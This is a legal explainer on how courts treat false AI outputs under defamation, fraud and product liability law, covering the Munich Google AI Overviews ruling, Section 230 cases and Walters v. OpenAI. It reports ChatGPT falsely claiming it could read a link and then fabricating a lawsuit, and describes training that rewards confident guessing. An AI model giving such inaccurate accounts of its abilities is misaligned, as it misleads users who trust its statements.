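# How courts have applied defamation, fraud and product liability law to AI outputs

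## How the three claims work, and how far a court ruling reaches

In lawsuits over false or harmful AI outputs, US judges have mostly used rules that existed long before the technology. Defamation covers false statements that damage a reputation, fraud covers lies that cost the listener money, and product liability covers defective goods that injure people. All three belong to tort law, which lets a person who suffers a wrong sue the wrongdoer, usually for money. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) describes tort as largely state law, which judges rather than legislatures developed case by case. Judges can therefore extend it to chatbots without waiting for a statute, and judges in different states can extend it differently.

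Defamation law assumes a human speaker, fraud law a liar, and product liability law a manufacturer. AI outputs do not fit any of these easily. An output is the text, images or actions that a system produces in response to a prompt or task. It involves a provider, the company that builds the model or offers it to the public, and often a deployer, a business that uses someone else's model in its own service. Usually nobody at either company has seen the disputed sentence before a user reads it. Lawyers use "attribution" to mean treating an output as the statement or act of a particular person or company.

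### How a model produces a fluent false sentence

A large language model learns from text which words are likely to follow which. It writes by drawing on those probabilities, and nothing in that process requires it to check a sentence against the facts. A hallucination is a false statement that a model generates and presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) showed why hallucinations appear even when every sentence in the training text is true. They proved that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate on the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the newly trained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.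 Companies then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors, but most of the tests they use give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing. Human raters also encourage guessing, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), because they often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

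### What a plaintiff must prove

The plaintiff (the person suing) normally has to prove every element of a claim, so a defendant needs to defeat only one. In the table, a dagger marks each element that depends on what the defendant knew or intended. The fraud column also shows where negligent misrepresentation, a related but lesser claim, differs from fraud.

| | Defamation | Fraud | Product liability |
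|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | A false statement of fact about the plaintiff that would damage the plaintiff's reputation | A false statement of an important fact | A product that the defendant sold as a commercial seller |
| **What else must be true of it** | Publication: the defendant communicated it to at least one person other than the plaintiff † | The defendant meant someone to rely on it †. Negligent misrepresentation: the defendant supplied it to guide others in business | The product was defective when sold, because of its design or because it lacked an adequate warning |
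| **Fault** | Negligence for some plaintiffs, actual malice † for others | Scienter †. Negligent misrepresentation: lack of reasonable care | None, in principle |
| **Link to the harm** | The statement hurt the plaintiff's standing with others | The plaintiff justifiably relied on the statement | The defect caused the injury |
| **Harm** | Damage to reputation, which courts sometimes presume | Financial loss | Injury to a person or to property |

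Negligence is not marked with a dagger because courts judge it by conduct. It means failing to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken, so even a sincere defendant can be negligent.

Defamation law protects a person's reputation. In The ALI Adviser's *Project Spotlight*, an interview from March 2026, the law professor Lyrissa Lidsky gives the example of a caller who tells you that you are a criminal. The call may distress you, but you have no defamation claim because nobody else's opinion of you has changed. The statement must also be verifiable, which excludes pure opinion. According to the Digital Media Law Project, public figures and anyone suing over a matter of public concern must prove the statement false, while in purely private disputes many states make the defendant prove it true.

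In defamation law, whether someone has published a statement depends partly on their state of mind. Robert Post, Lidsky's co-author on a new summary of defamation law, explains in the same interview that people publish a defamation only if they know the content of what they pass on. An older definition, quoted by the UK Human Rights Blog in *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025), covers communication "intentionally or by a negligent act". Neither definition clearly covers an AI-generated sentence that no employee has read. Both come from the Restatements, in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, sets out the common law. Courts rely heavily on the Restatements but do not have to follow them. The institute's members approved the first draft of the new defamation volume in 2026, subject to amendments, and its page for the *Restatement of the Law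 Third, Torts* lists sections on the elements, publication and fault.

Of the three claims, fraud depends most heavily on a guilty mind, or scienter, which usually means knowing that a statement is false or being reckless about whether it is. Without scienter, the remaining claim is negligent misrepresentation, which is narrower. The Restatement rule, which the South Carolina Bar reprints in *Negligent Misrepresentation* (2021), applies to people who supply false information for the guidance of others in their business transactions, if they do so in the course of business or in a deal in which they have a financial interest. Those others can recover money they lost by justifiably relying on the information if the supplier did not take reasonable care. A chapter on Arizona law, also titled *Negligent Misrepresentation*, explains that the claim is limited because judges see an obvious need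 to deter deliberate lies but a weaker case for holding people liable for careless statements.

Product liability is the standard example of strict liability, which does not depend on proof of carelessness or intent, but its tests resemble those for negligence. Under the Restatement text in an NYU Law (2014) course outline, a product has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks. Similarly, its warnings are inadequate when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced the danger. "Foreseeable" and "reasonable" are negligence terms, and some states' courts say openly that they apply negligence principles here. Even so, the plaintiff need not show what anyone at the company actually knew. A harder obstacle for AI cases is that many courts have applied these rules only to tangible things such as cars and drugs, as the Congressional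 Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) recounts. Some courts have lately applied them to software, including a Florida federal court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot.

To prove causation, a plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the defect or careless act, and that the connection is close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. Lawyers call the second requirement proximate cause, and it typically limits liability to harm the defendant could reasonably have anticipated. The same requirements apply to an ordinary negligence claim, in which the plaintiff must also show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it.

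### Public figures, private figures

The fault row of the defamation column has two parts because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech and the press. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court ruled that a public official must prove actual malice to win a defamation suit. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was; spite is irrelevant. The Court later extended the rule to public figures.

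The U.S. Supreme Court set the rule for private plaintiffs in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, represented the family of a youth whom a policeman had shot dead. A magazine called Gertz a "Leninist", implied that he had a criminal record and accused him of helping to frame the policeman, all falsely. The Court held that Gertz was a private figure and did not have to prove actual malice. States may choose their own standard for private plaintiffs as long as it requires fault, and most use negligence.

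The Court treated the groups differently because public figures can usually reach an audience when they answer a false statement, and because most of them sought the attention that exposed them to it. Some people are famous enough to count as public figures for all purposes. More often, a person steps into one controversy and becomes a public figure only on that issue. Gertz had published books and served on civic bodies, but none of the prospective jurors had heard of him.

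Private plaintiffs who rely on the easier test can recover less. Unless they prove actual malice, *Gertz* limits them to compensation for actual injury, which includes humiliation and mental suffering as well as lost money, and rules out punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. A later decision relaxed these limits for speech on purely private matters. American law does not require private plaintiffs to prove intent, contrary to a remark in a UK Human Rights Blog article, which itself later discusses a company that need prove only negligence.

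Actual malice is hard to prove. The plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence that the publisher was highly aware that the statement was probably false, and a failure to investigate is not enough by itself. In *Gertz*, the lower courts found no actual malice because the editor checked nothing and knew nothing about Gertz beyond what was in the article. That makes the case a difficult precedent for anyone suing a company whose staff never see the outputs. The rule looks secure for now. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alan Dershowitz's suit against CNN, which offered a chance to revisit *Sullivan*, and only Justices Thomas and Gorsuch dissented, as Quinn reported in *Supreme Court turns away Alan Dershowitz's defamation case against CNN*.

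### What a ruling proves

A US civil case starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out the allegations. The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case at once. The judge hears no evidence at this stage. The judge assumes the allegations are true and draws inferences in the plaintiff's favor, as the Vermont Supreme Court puts it, then decides whether they would add up to a valid claim. When a judge denies the motion and lets an AI lawsuit proceed, the ruling means only that the allegations would support a valid claim if they were true.

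The case then moves to discovery, when each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial, which the judge grants only if no material fact is in real dispute. That ruling rests on evidence, but only the evidence in that case, so another plaintiff with stronger documents may do better. If the judge refuses, the case goes to trial, and the loser can appeal.

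*Gertz* went through nearly all of this. The magazine's publisher lost its motion to dismiss in 1969 and its motion for summary judgment in 1970. A jury awarded Gertz $50,000, but the trial judge then changed his mind about the legal standard and entered judgment for the publisher, and the court of appeals agreed. In 1974, five years after the article appeared, the Supreme Court reversed and ordered a new trial, so it would have been wrong to report any of the earlier outcomes as settled law.

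In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued over a false embezzlement story. The court denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss in January 2024 without giving reasons, then granted OpenAI summary judgment in May 2025. The law firm Haynes Boone cautions that the decision represents the views of one trial court. Other judges may find such a ruling persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. An appeals court's published decisions generally bind the trial courts below it. Each state's highest court has the final word on that state's tort law, so a federal judge applying Florida law is partly predicting how the Florida Supreme Court would rule. The US Supreme Court binds all courts on federal questions, such as the constitutional limits in *Gertz*, but it does not decide questions of state law, such as what counts as a product in Minnesota.

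Many cases never produce a ruling on the main question. Haynes Boone found only a handful of reported suits alleging defamation by AI, and most had settled or were still pending. A settlement doesn't decide any legal question. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service said the health-related AI suits it surveyed, including those over character chatbots, were generally at an early stage, with no findings yet on the merits.

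A German court can order a company to stop spreading a falsehood about someone without finding anyone at fault, but damages ordinarily require intent or negligence. Such an order against an AI provider therefore does not prove that the provider was careless.

### One false sentence, three claims

Suppose a woman with diabetes asks a chatbot about the pharmacy where she buys her insulin, and the reply says, "In March, regulators recalled insulin from Alder Street Pharmacy after finding counterfeit vials." There was no recall. She throws her supply away, spends $400 on replacements, goes two days without a dose while she waits, and ends up in the hospital.

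The pharmacy sues the provider for defamation. The sentence is false, names the business and would damage any pharmacy's reputation, and one reader can be enough for publication if the court attributes the words to the provider. Fault is the element most in doubt. As a private plaintiff, the pharmacy would probably have to show negligence by identifying a precaution that a reasonable provider would have taken. If the sentence had accused a senator, the senator would have to prove that the provider knew this statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, which would be hard because nobody at the provider had read it.

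The main problem with the customer's fraud claim is scienter. She relied on the sentence and lost money, but no one at the provider knew it was false or meant her to act on it. Negligent misrepresentation doesn't require scienter, but the Restatement rule covers guidance in business transactions, and buying medicine for oneself is hard to describe as one. Even if that claim succeeded, it would return only her $400 and wouldn't cover her hospital costs.

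A product liability claim could cover her hospital bills, and she would not have to prove what anyone knew. But she must persuade the court that a chatbot is a product and that her complaint concerns its design, not merely the information in one answer, and both points are uncertain. She might propose an alternative design that checks any claim about a recall against the regulator's public list before displaying it. The provider would reply that such a check is impractical, that an on-screen notice already warned her about mistakes, and that she threw the vials away without calling the pharmacy.

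## Whose statement is a chatbot's output?

Any claim over words starts with attribution, so the pharmacy in the insulin example has to show that the false sentence was the provider's statement before it can argue about negligence. Attribution is easy with a newspaper, because an editor chose to print the article. A chatbot's answer could be attributed to the provider, the deployer, the user who asked the question, or the people who wrote the web pages that the system drew on. The software itself does not count as a speaker, since nobody can collect damages from it, and a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

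In May 2026, a Munich court examined the question in detail in a case against Google. The court applied German law, and its judgment does not bind American courts. But the US statute on online services raises much the same issue of whether a company supplied the disputed words or passed on someone else's.

### Google's false overviews about two publishers

Google's AI Overviews are generated summaries that appear above the ordinary search results. On 20 January 2026 someone searched for Verlagshaus24, the online shop of a Munich publisher, together with "Betrugsmasche" ("scam"), a word that Google's autocomplete suggested for that name. The overview began with "Yes" and said the business was known for dubious practices. It linked the publisher and a subsidiary, which publishes as GeraMond, to subscription traps and to companies unconnected to either of them. A second search six days later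 produced a similar overview, which added that the publisher billed customers on the basis of phone calls that never took place. The first source listed in the overviews was a law firm's warning that mentioned neither publisher.

The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February a search still brought up much the same accusations. Two weeks later Google asked for more information. The overviews eventually changed, and some then included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

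The publishers asked for a preliminary injunction, a fast, provisional order that a German court can grant on affidavits and documents without a full trial. On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I granted most of their request in case 26 O 869/26 (LG München I, 2026).

### Why the court called them Google's own statements

German courts issue no-fault orders against a *Störer*, or interferer. A direct interferer causes the harm by its own conduct, while an indirect interferer knowingly contributes to it, for example by supporting what someone else does. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* explains that courts have long treated search engines as indirect interferers, which become liable only after someone notifies them of an obvious infringement. Google relied on that rule, arguing that it was only displaying other people's information automatically and that the publishers'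 complaints had not revealed an obvious infringement.

The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had already ruled that a search engine is directly responsible for content that it has made its own, judged from the viewpoint of a reasonable average user. It also said that courts should be cautious about finding that a search engine has done so.

Even so, the Munich judges held that the overviews were Google's own statements. Unlike a list of search results, the overviews answered the question "Is this company a scam?" with a "Yes". They also sorted the material under headings that the linked pages did not use, such as the typical features of the supposed scam, and ended with advice for customers. The judges reasoned that Google was responsible for the output because it had introduced the AI, offered it to the public, and was the only one able to influence the algorithms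 behind it.

The court put most weight on the invented claims. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious companies or accused them of frequently changing names. Those accusations first appeared in the overview, so only Google could have been their source.

Taken alone, the point about invention would make providers responsible only for hallucinations. The points about wording and control would make them responsible for much more, since every provider controls its model and almost every generated summary has its own wording. The court did go beyond hallucinations. Customers' reviews may have been the source of some accusations, such as that the publishers ignored letters and kept demanding money from people who had already paid. The judges held that Google had made these accusations its own too, by building new sentences on them. German law required Google to show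 that such damaging claims were true, and a few anonymous reviews were not enough.

### Why the search-engine precedents did not help

Google's defence rested on two rulings of the Federal Court of Justice. In the first, from 2018, the court refused to make search engines check the pages they list. It reasoned that people cannot use the internet without search engines, and that a duty to check everything could put them out of business. A search engine also has no contact with the people who write the pages and usually cannot find out whether what they write is true. A search engine therefore has to act only when a specific complaint reveals a violation that is clear at first glance.

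The Munich court found that neither reason applied to AI Overviews. Google can discover that an overview contains a claim its sources lack by comparing the two texts, without contacting anyone. And people can find their way around the internet with a list of links, so the overview is a convenience. That second point could weaken if people come to depend on generated answers as they did on links. Google said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but it offered no evidence.

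In the other ruling, from 2013, the Federal Court of Justice held a search engine responsible in principle for its autocomplete suggestions, because its own program creates the combinations of terms. But the court required the search engine to act only once it knew of a possible violation. The Munich judges thought an overview went well beyond autocomplete because it answers a question instead of proposing one.

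### Links and the known unreliability of AI

Google also argued that users see the links, understand that the summary is based on other people's pages, and know not to trust AI blindly. The court was willing to assume that users can check an overview and know that they should. It still held Google liable, because a speaker is responsible for a false statement even if the listener could have checked it.

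The judges borrowed a rule from German newspaper cases, which recognize a "front-page reader" who reads only the headlines. If a headline makes a complete claim by itself, the publisher is liable for that claim regardless of what the article says. Google's AI overviews also made complete claims by themselves, and nothing in their text suggested they might be unreliable. The court added that Google could hardly promote the feature as useful while expecting everyone to check each link. A provider that puts a prominent warning beside every answer would have a better argument than Google had, but it would still have to explain why people should use a summary they need to check line by line.

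### The gap in protection and the question of notice

The court also considered how the search-engine rule would affect victims. Someone defamed by a web page can sue its author, but the publishers had no author to sue over the invented claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the victim of a falsehood that takes some investigation to expose would have nobody to sue.

This is a good argument against requiring the violation to be obvious, but a weaker one against requiring a complaint, since a victim who can force a correction by complaining has a remedy, at least for the future. The judges seem to have seen the difference, because they wrote in paragraph 45 that one might consider a duty to check only after somebody points out a possible violation. They did not have to decide this, since it was undisputed that the publishers had complained by email and through the form. So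 the ruling does not settle whether a provider is liable for a false overview that nobody has reported. Once a complaint arrives, though, the provider has to compare the overview with its sources even if the error is not obvious. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (Grünecker, 2026) suggests that this duty may matter more to search companies than attribution.

European Union law did not protect Google either. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a company that hosts other people's content is not liable for it unless the company learns that the content is illegal and fails to remove it. The Munich court held that Google was doing more than hosting. It also pointed out that the same article lets national courts order a service to stop an infringement, so the immunity could not have blocked an injunction under German law even if it had applied. The immunity would matter more in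 a suit for damages.

### Free expression, the remedy and the appeal

German constitutional law strongly protects opinions, even unreasonable ones. The court classed the main accusation, that the publishers were known for dubious practices, as an opinion because its factual claims and judgments could not be separated. Google could in principle rely on freedom of expression despite being a foreign company. But the judges gave that interest little weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and it expressed no person's conviction, and because offering AI search was mainly a business activity. The accusation also rested on a false connection between the publishers and other companies.

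The court treated the overview as Google's statement but hardly as Google's opinion. These findings are compatible because an interferer is liable for causing harm, whether or not it believes the statement. The same combination would face a much stronger constitutional tradition of protecting speech in the United States, where providers have argued that free speech protects chatbot output.

The order forbids Google to repeat the listed accusations. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or, if the fine is not paid, detention for members of its management. Google had argued that the texts were already gone, but it had not signed a binding promise to stop, and it could not rule out that its algorithms would generate them again. The judges also refused to limit the order to Germany.

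The publishers lost on two points. The first was a claim that they worked with a particular debt collector. The publishers had not disproved this claim, and the court did not think it damaging enough to make Google prove it. The second was an accusation that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious manner. It appeared in neither overview, and the court would not ban a statement that readers might only have inferred. Google had to pay 80% of the court fees and each publisher 10%. The court awarded no damages because the case was about stopping the statements.

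Google told reporters that it invests heavily in the quality of the overviews and that the vast majority are accurate. Connor (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that the ruling was not yet final and that Google said it would appeal. Reuters, as relayed by the Russian site Ferra.ru, reported that Google considers the ruling wrong but concedes that overviews sometimes misread web pages or miss their context. No appeal decision had appeared in public reports by early December 2026.

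### Grok in Hamburg, and the other German rulings

The Hamburg Regional Court had reached a similar result eight months earlier, with far less explanation. In August 2025 the X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, replied to a user with a list of German organizations that supposedly depended on state money. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, which Grok said got a high share of its income from federal funds. Campact denied receiving any public money, directly or indirectly. On 23 September 2025 the court granted a preliminary injunction in *Campact v. xAI* without an oral hearing (LG Hamburg, 2025).

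In two sentences, the order holds xAI responsible for the posts because it operated the account and had made them its own by presenting them there. The court added that readers can take a post as fact even if an AI wrote it, and might trust Grok more because it describes its own statements as fact-based. As in Munich, the company had to show that the damaging claim was true. xAI submitted nothing on that point, so the order shows little about how the reasoning would hold up against a determined defence. The order was also open to challenge, and the main proceedings were still pending when heise's *LG Hamburg* covered it.

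The two courts relied on different facts, which matters for a company that deploys someone else's chatbot. Google had built its system and controlled the algorithms. A shop that puts another company's chatbot on its website does neither, but like the operator of an account, it presents the chatbot's words to the public under its own name. The Hamburg reasoning would therefore apply to the shop more easily than the part of the Munich judgment about control.

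On 24 September 2026 a third court, the Aachen Regional Court, followed Munich and granted a doctor a preliminary injunction against Google. Google's AI Mode, a part of the search engine that writes full answers, had attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which involved another former professor. The doctor wrote to Google the day he discovered this, but Google said it would take no action, and a lawyer's letter also failed. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, quotes the judges' remark that Google could have put the doctor's objections to its own AI and would have learned that the statements were false. Because the doctor had complained twice, the court did not have to decide whether liability can begin without a complaint.

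A Berlin ruling points the other way, though less directly than some commentary suggests. On 1 June 2026 the Berlin Regional Court II rejected a perfume maker's claims over Google's AI answers, which named its brands while directing users to cheaper imitations. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that this was mainly a trademark case, so the maker had to show that Google used the brands in its own commercial communication. The court thought that users see the answers as a search format and know that Google does not sell perfume. The answers also stayed close to the ordinary search results and included a link for each statement.

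A court could accept both rulings, because a company can make a factual claim about a perfume without advertising it. Grünecker nevertheless prefers the Berlin approach. It argues that search engines have always processed information automatically, and asks why putting the result into sentences should make the company the speaker. It also warns that broad liability would encourage companies to suppress lawful answers. The first objection has little force for a text like the one about the publishers, because sorting other people's pages would not have produced the accusation. It is more persuasive for an accurate summary.

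The German rulings do not go as far as Vetrugno, who sees the courts converging and concludes that any company offering a generative system to the public is now responsible for its output. The orders from Munich, Hamburg and Aachen are provisional. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false overview could be unlawful but dismissed a surgeon's case because the overview was not false, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. German procedure does not let preliminary injunction cases reach the Federal Court of Justice. The issue is more likely to get there through a case from Hamm, where the higher regional court based a similar duty on unfair-competition law in May 2026 and allowed an appeal.

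### Section 230 and content that others supply

In the United States the issue arises under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that another "information content provider" supplied. If someone defames a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue that person but not Meta. The protection is broader than Germany's, because a US platform can generally leave a user's defamatory post online without becoming liable, even after the victim has reported it.

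Immunity under Section 230 depends on who provided the information. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it, so one statement can have two providers. A company that helped create a statement is not immune from liability for it.

On that wording, a chatbot's invented sentence looks unprotected. Brown, in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, reports that Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote the law, takes that view. The law professors Volokh and Bambauer (2026) agree in *Can AI Libel You*. Providers might reply that a model only remixes words from its training data, all of which other people wrote. According to an article in the Daily Journal, Volokh answers that people also speak by rearranging words they have met before, and nobody excuses their libels for that reason. The providers' argument is also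 too broad, since it would make them immune for a false accusation that no person had ever made.

A second part of Section 230 protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. The Daily Journal article argues that this protection does not help chatbot companies either, because it assumes that the material came from someone else.

### Summaries and quotations

The case for immunity is stronger when the answer draws on a real source. Suppose a blogger has falsely accused Alder Street Pharmacy of selling counterfeit insulin, and a chatbot finds the post. If the chatbot quotes the blogger's sentence and links to the post, the blogger supplied the information and the provider has a strong claim to immunity. If the chatbot instead attaches Alder Street's name to a report about another pharmacy, as Google's overviews did with the publishers, nobody else supplied the accusation.

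An accurate paraphrase is harder to attribute because the model chose the words but the blogger made the accusation. Courts often ask whether a service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful, and the provider can argue that it changed only the phrasing. The pharmacy would look for meaning that the paraphrase added, as when a summary drops the word "alleged" and turns a suspicion into an accusation. Immunity matters a great deal here because, without it, a person who repeats a libel is ordinarily as liable as the one who started it.

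Some lawyers expect courts to favour the companies. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that courts have stretched Section 230 as far as possible and will continue to. Some courts have protected companies whose algorithms are "content neutral", meaning that they treat material the same whatever its message. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to deny AI companies Section 230 immunity, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it.

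Those decisions mostly concern algorithms that choose which existing posts to show, and appeals courts disagree even about those. The Second and Ninth Circuits held in 2019 that recommending users' content was protected, while the Third Circuit held in 2024 that TikTok's recommendations to a child were not, as Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) recounts. A chatbot provider would have to persuade a court that writing a new sentence is more like sorting posts than creating a post.

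A dispute over personal data suggests how that argument could fail. The data company LiveRamp compiled files on people from information that others supplied. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes a ruling that LiveRamp was itself a content provider because it was at least partly responsible for creating the files. An AI summary similarly combines other people's material into a new document.

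### What US courts have decided

The law firm Crowell wrote in August 2026 that no court had yet decided whether Section 230 covers generative features that evaluate, transform or summarize content. The closest ruling is *Bouck v. Meta*, about fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The plaintiffs lost money on a Chinese penny stock that scammers promoted so they could sell their own shares at a high price. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta's advertising tool, Advantage+ Creative, had used AI to write some of the false text and make the images.

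On 24 March 2026, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the wording without the scammers' prompts, but said "that language is still the creation of Meta." *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) suggests one reading of the ruling, in which the immunity would not cover new text but would still cover text that a model copies word for word from its index or from the user.

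The same judge reached the opposite result that day in a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*. Those plaintiffs alleged that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements, but not that its AI had written them. The judge held Meta immune because the scammers alone had created the false content. The scams in the two cases were similar, so the different results depended on who had allegedly written the advertisements.

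*Bouck* is still a weak precedent. It concerned fraud and advertising, and Baran, Kim and Halberstadter stress that the judge was ruling only on a motion to dismiss. The case ended on 11 June 2026 because of the same allegation that had defeated the immunity. The judge reasoned that if Meta had made false statements that led people to buy shares, the suit was really about securities fraud, and a federal statute bars such claims under state law. A defamation plaintiff would not face that obstacle.

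Two other rulings from the same federal district suggest where a platform's immunity ends. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the court let a suit over scam advertisements proceed because Meta's tools had allegedly improved the ads. AI moderation leaves users' words unchanged, and in *Ryan v. X* (2024) the court held that a platform keeps its immunity when it uses AI to moderate posts.

An appeals court may take years to settle this question. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that a company cannot immediately appeal a trial judge's denial of Section 230 immunity (Cope 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*). A provider that loses the argument must normally defend the whole case before it can appeal, and many will settle first. If a judge instead dismisses the entire suit under Section 230, the plaintiff can appeal immediately,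 so the first appellate ruling on chatbot output may well come from a case that the provider won in the trial court.

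## Would a reasonable reader believe it? Walters v. OpenAI

Even when a false sentence counts as the provider's own statement, it defames someone only if a reasonable reader could take it as fact. Google told the Munich court that users know not to trust AI blindly, but it lost. OpenAI made a similar argument in *Walters v. OpenAI*, and on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, granted it summary judgment. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) still described the decision as among the first of its kind a year later.

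### The exchange with ChatGPT

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio shows about gun rights. His friend Frederick Riehl edits AmmoLand.com, a gun news site, and in 2023 sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, an advocacy group. On 3 May 2023 the foundation sued Washington State's attorney general, Bob Ferguson, over his office's investigation of the group. Riehl received a press release with a link to the complaint, and later that day he asked ChatGPT for a summary.

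OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs the session from the chat logs. Riehl first pasted in passages from the complaint, and ChatGPT summarized them correctly. He then opened a new chat and entered only a link to the complaint. His version of ChatGPT had no internet connection, and it replied that it could not read or retrieve documents. Riehl entered the link again. This time ChatGPT apologized and described a lawsuit against an unnamed treasurer and chief financial officer accused of embezzling the foundation's money. When Riehl asked again whether it could read the link, ChatGPT said yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters, who had never held either post.

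Riehl kept asking, and ChatGPT eventually produced the full text of a complaint in a case called *Gottlieb v. Walters*. Alan Gottlieb heads the foundation, but the case did not exist, and its case number belonged to an unrelated one. When Riehl asked for news reports, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021, long before the foundation sued. Riehl called Gottlieb, who told him the story was made up. Within about an hour and a half, Riehl had established that it was false, and he never published it. The next day he and Walters entered the same prompts and could not reproduce the error. Walters sued a month later.

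Riehl had more reason than most people to doubt what ChatGPT told him. OpenAI warned him about errors when he logged in, in its terms of use, and under the text box, where it wrote that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". He had used the service for months and had seen it give "flat-out fictional" answers. He also had the real complaint, and as a member of the foundation's board he knew that Walters played no part in its finances.

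It is less clear what Riehl believed during those 90 minutes. OpenAI quoted his deposition testimony that he knew at once the summary was wrong. Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, quoted other parts of the deposition, where Riehl called the text "very convincing" and said he was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". He asked his business partner, who agreed that the accusations could be true and suggested checking with Gottlieb. Both accounts can be right, because Riehl could have known that ChatGPT had not summarized the Ferguson complaint and still wondered whether it had found a different lawsuit that did accuse his friend. OpenAI notes his testimony about this suspicion in a footnote to its brief, but argues that no reasonable user could have read the output that way.

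### Why the court found no defamatory meaning

In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. Cason asked how "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position" would have understood this one. According to the extracts in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, she relied on the disclaimers, Riehl's experience of fictional answers, ChatGPT's reply that it could not open the link, and the fact that the foundation sued after ChatGPT's cutoff date. The Covington lawyer Yaron Dori reports that the order also cites evidence from OpenAI's expert, who thought Riehl had contributed to the false answer by the way he prompted ChatGPT and by choosing to ignore the warnings.

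Cason concluded that such a reader would not have believed the accusation "without attempting to verify it". That is an odd test for whether a sentence states a fact, because people check claims they think might be true. The judge also found that Riehl did not believe the output. OpenAI had cited Georgia authority that a statement defames nobody if its only readers disbelieve it. But a judge deciding a motion for summary judgment is supposed to read disputed evidence in favor of the side opposing the motion, and Riehl's testimony about suspecting Walters was at least some evidence that he had believed it.

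Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* quotes Cason's remark that this ground alone was enough for OpenAI to win. The same article wrongly reports that the claim failed because nobody had published the output. OpenAI argued in a footnote that erroneous software output is not a publication under Georgia law, but told the judge she did not need to decide the point. Her other grounds were fault and damages, and either would have been enough on its own.

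### Fault

Under Georgia law, courts judge negligence by what a reasonable publisher with the normal skill and experience of its profession would have done. Plaintiffs usually prove this through an expert, but Walters had none. OpenAI's expert, Christopher Jules White, reported that all the major language models hallucinate, that OpenAI had gone to great lengths to reduce the problem, and that no company could feasibly check answers for accuracy as its model generates them. Walters did not try to rebut him. Cason found that OpenAI had used reasonable care in its efforts to reduce errors and in its warnings.

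Walters argued instead that releasing ChatGPT was negligent in itself. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*, his lawyer told the judge that a careful person would not release a system that "makes up random false statements about others". Cason answered that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would have to pay for every mistake no matter how careful it had been.

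Cason was right about that argument, but a plaintiff can make a narrower one. A provider could, for example, check quotations and web addresses before the user sees them. If an expert testified that such a check was practical and that the provider had skipped it, the plaintiff would have an ordinary negligence claim, and Cason's reasoning would not exclude it. White's evidence also concerned a model that could not open a web page, so it carries less weight in a case about a system that can look up its sources. Goldman's blog points out that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets its industry's standard, so a test based on industry practice will nearly always favor it, while smaller companies might fail.

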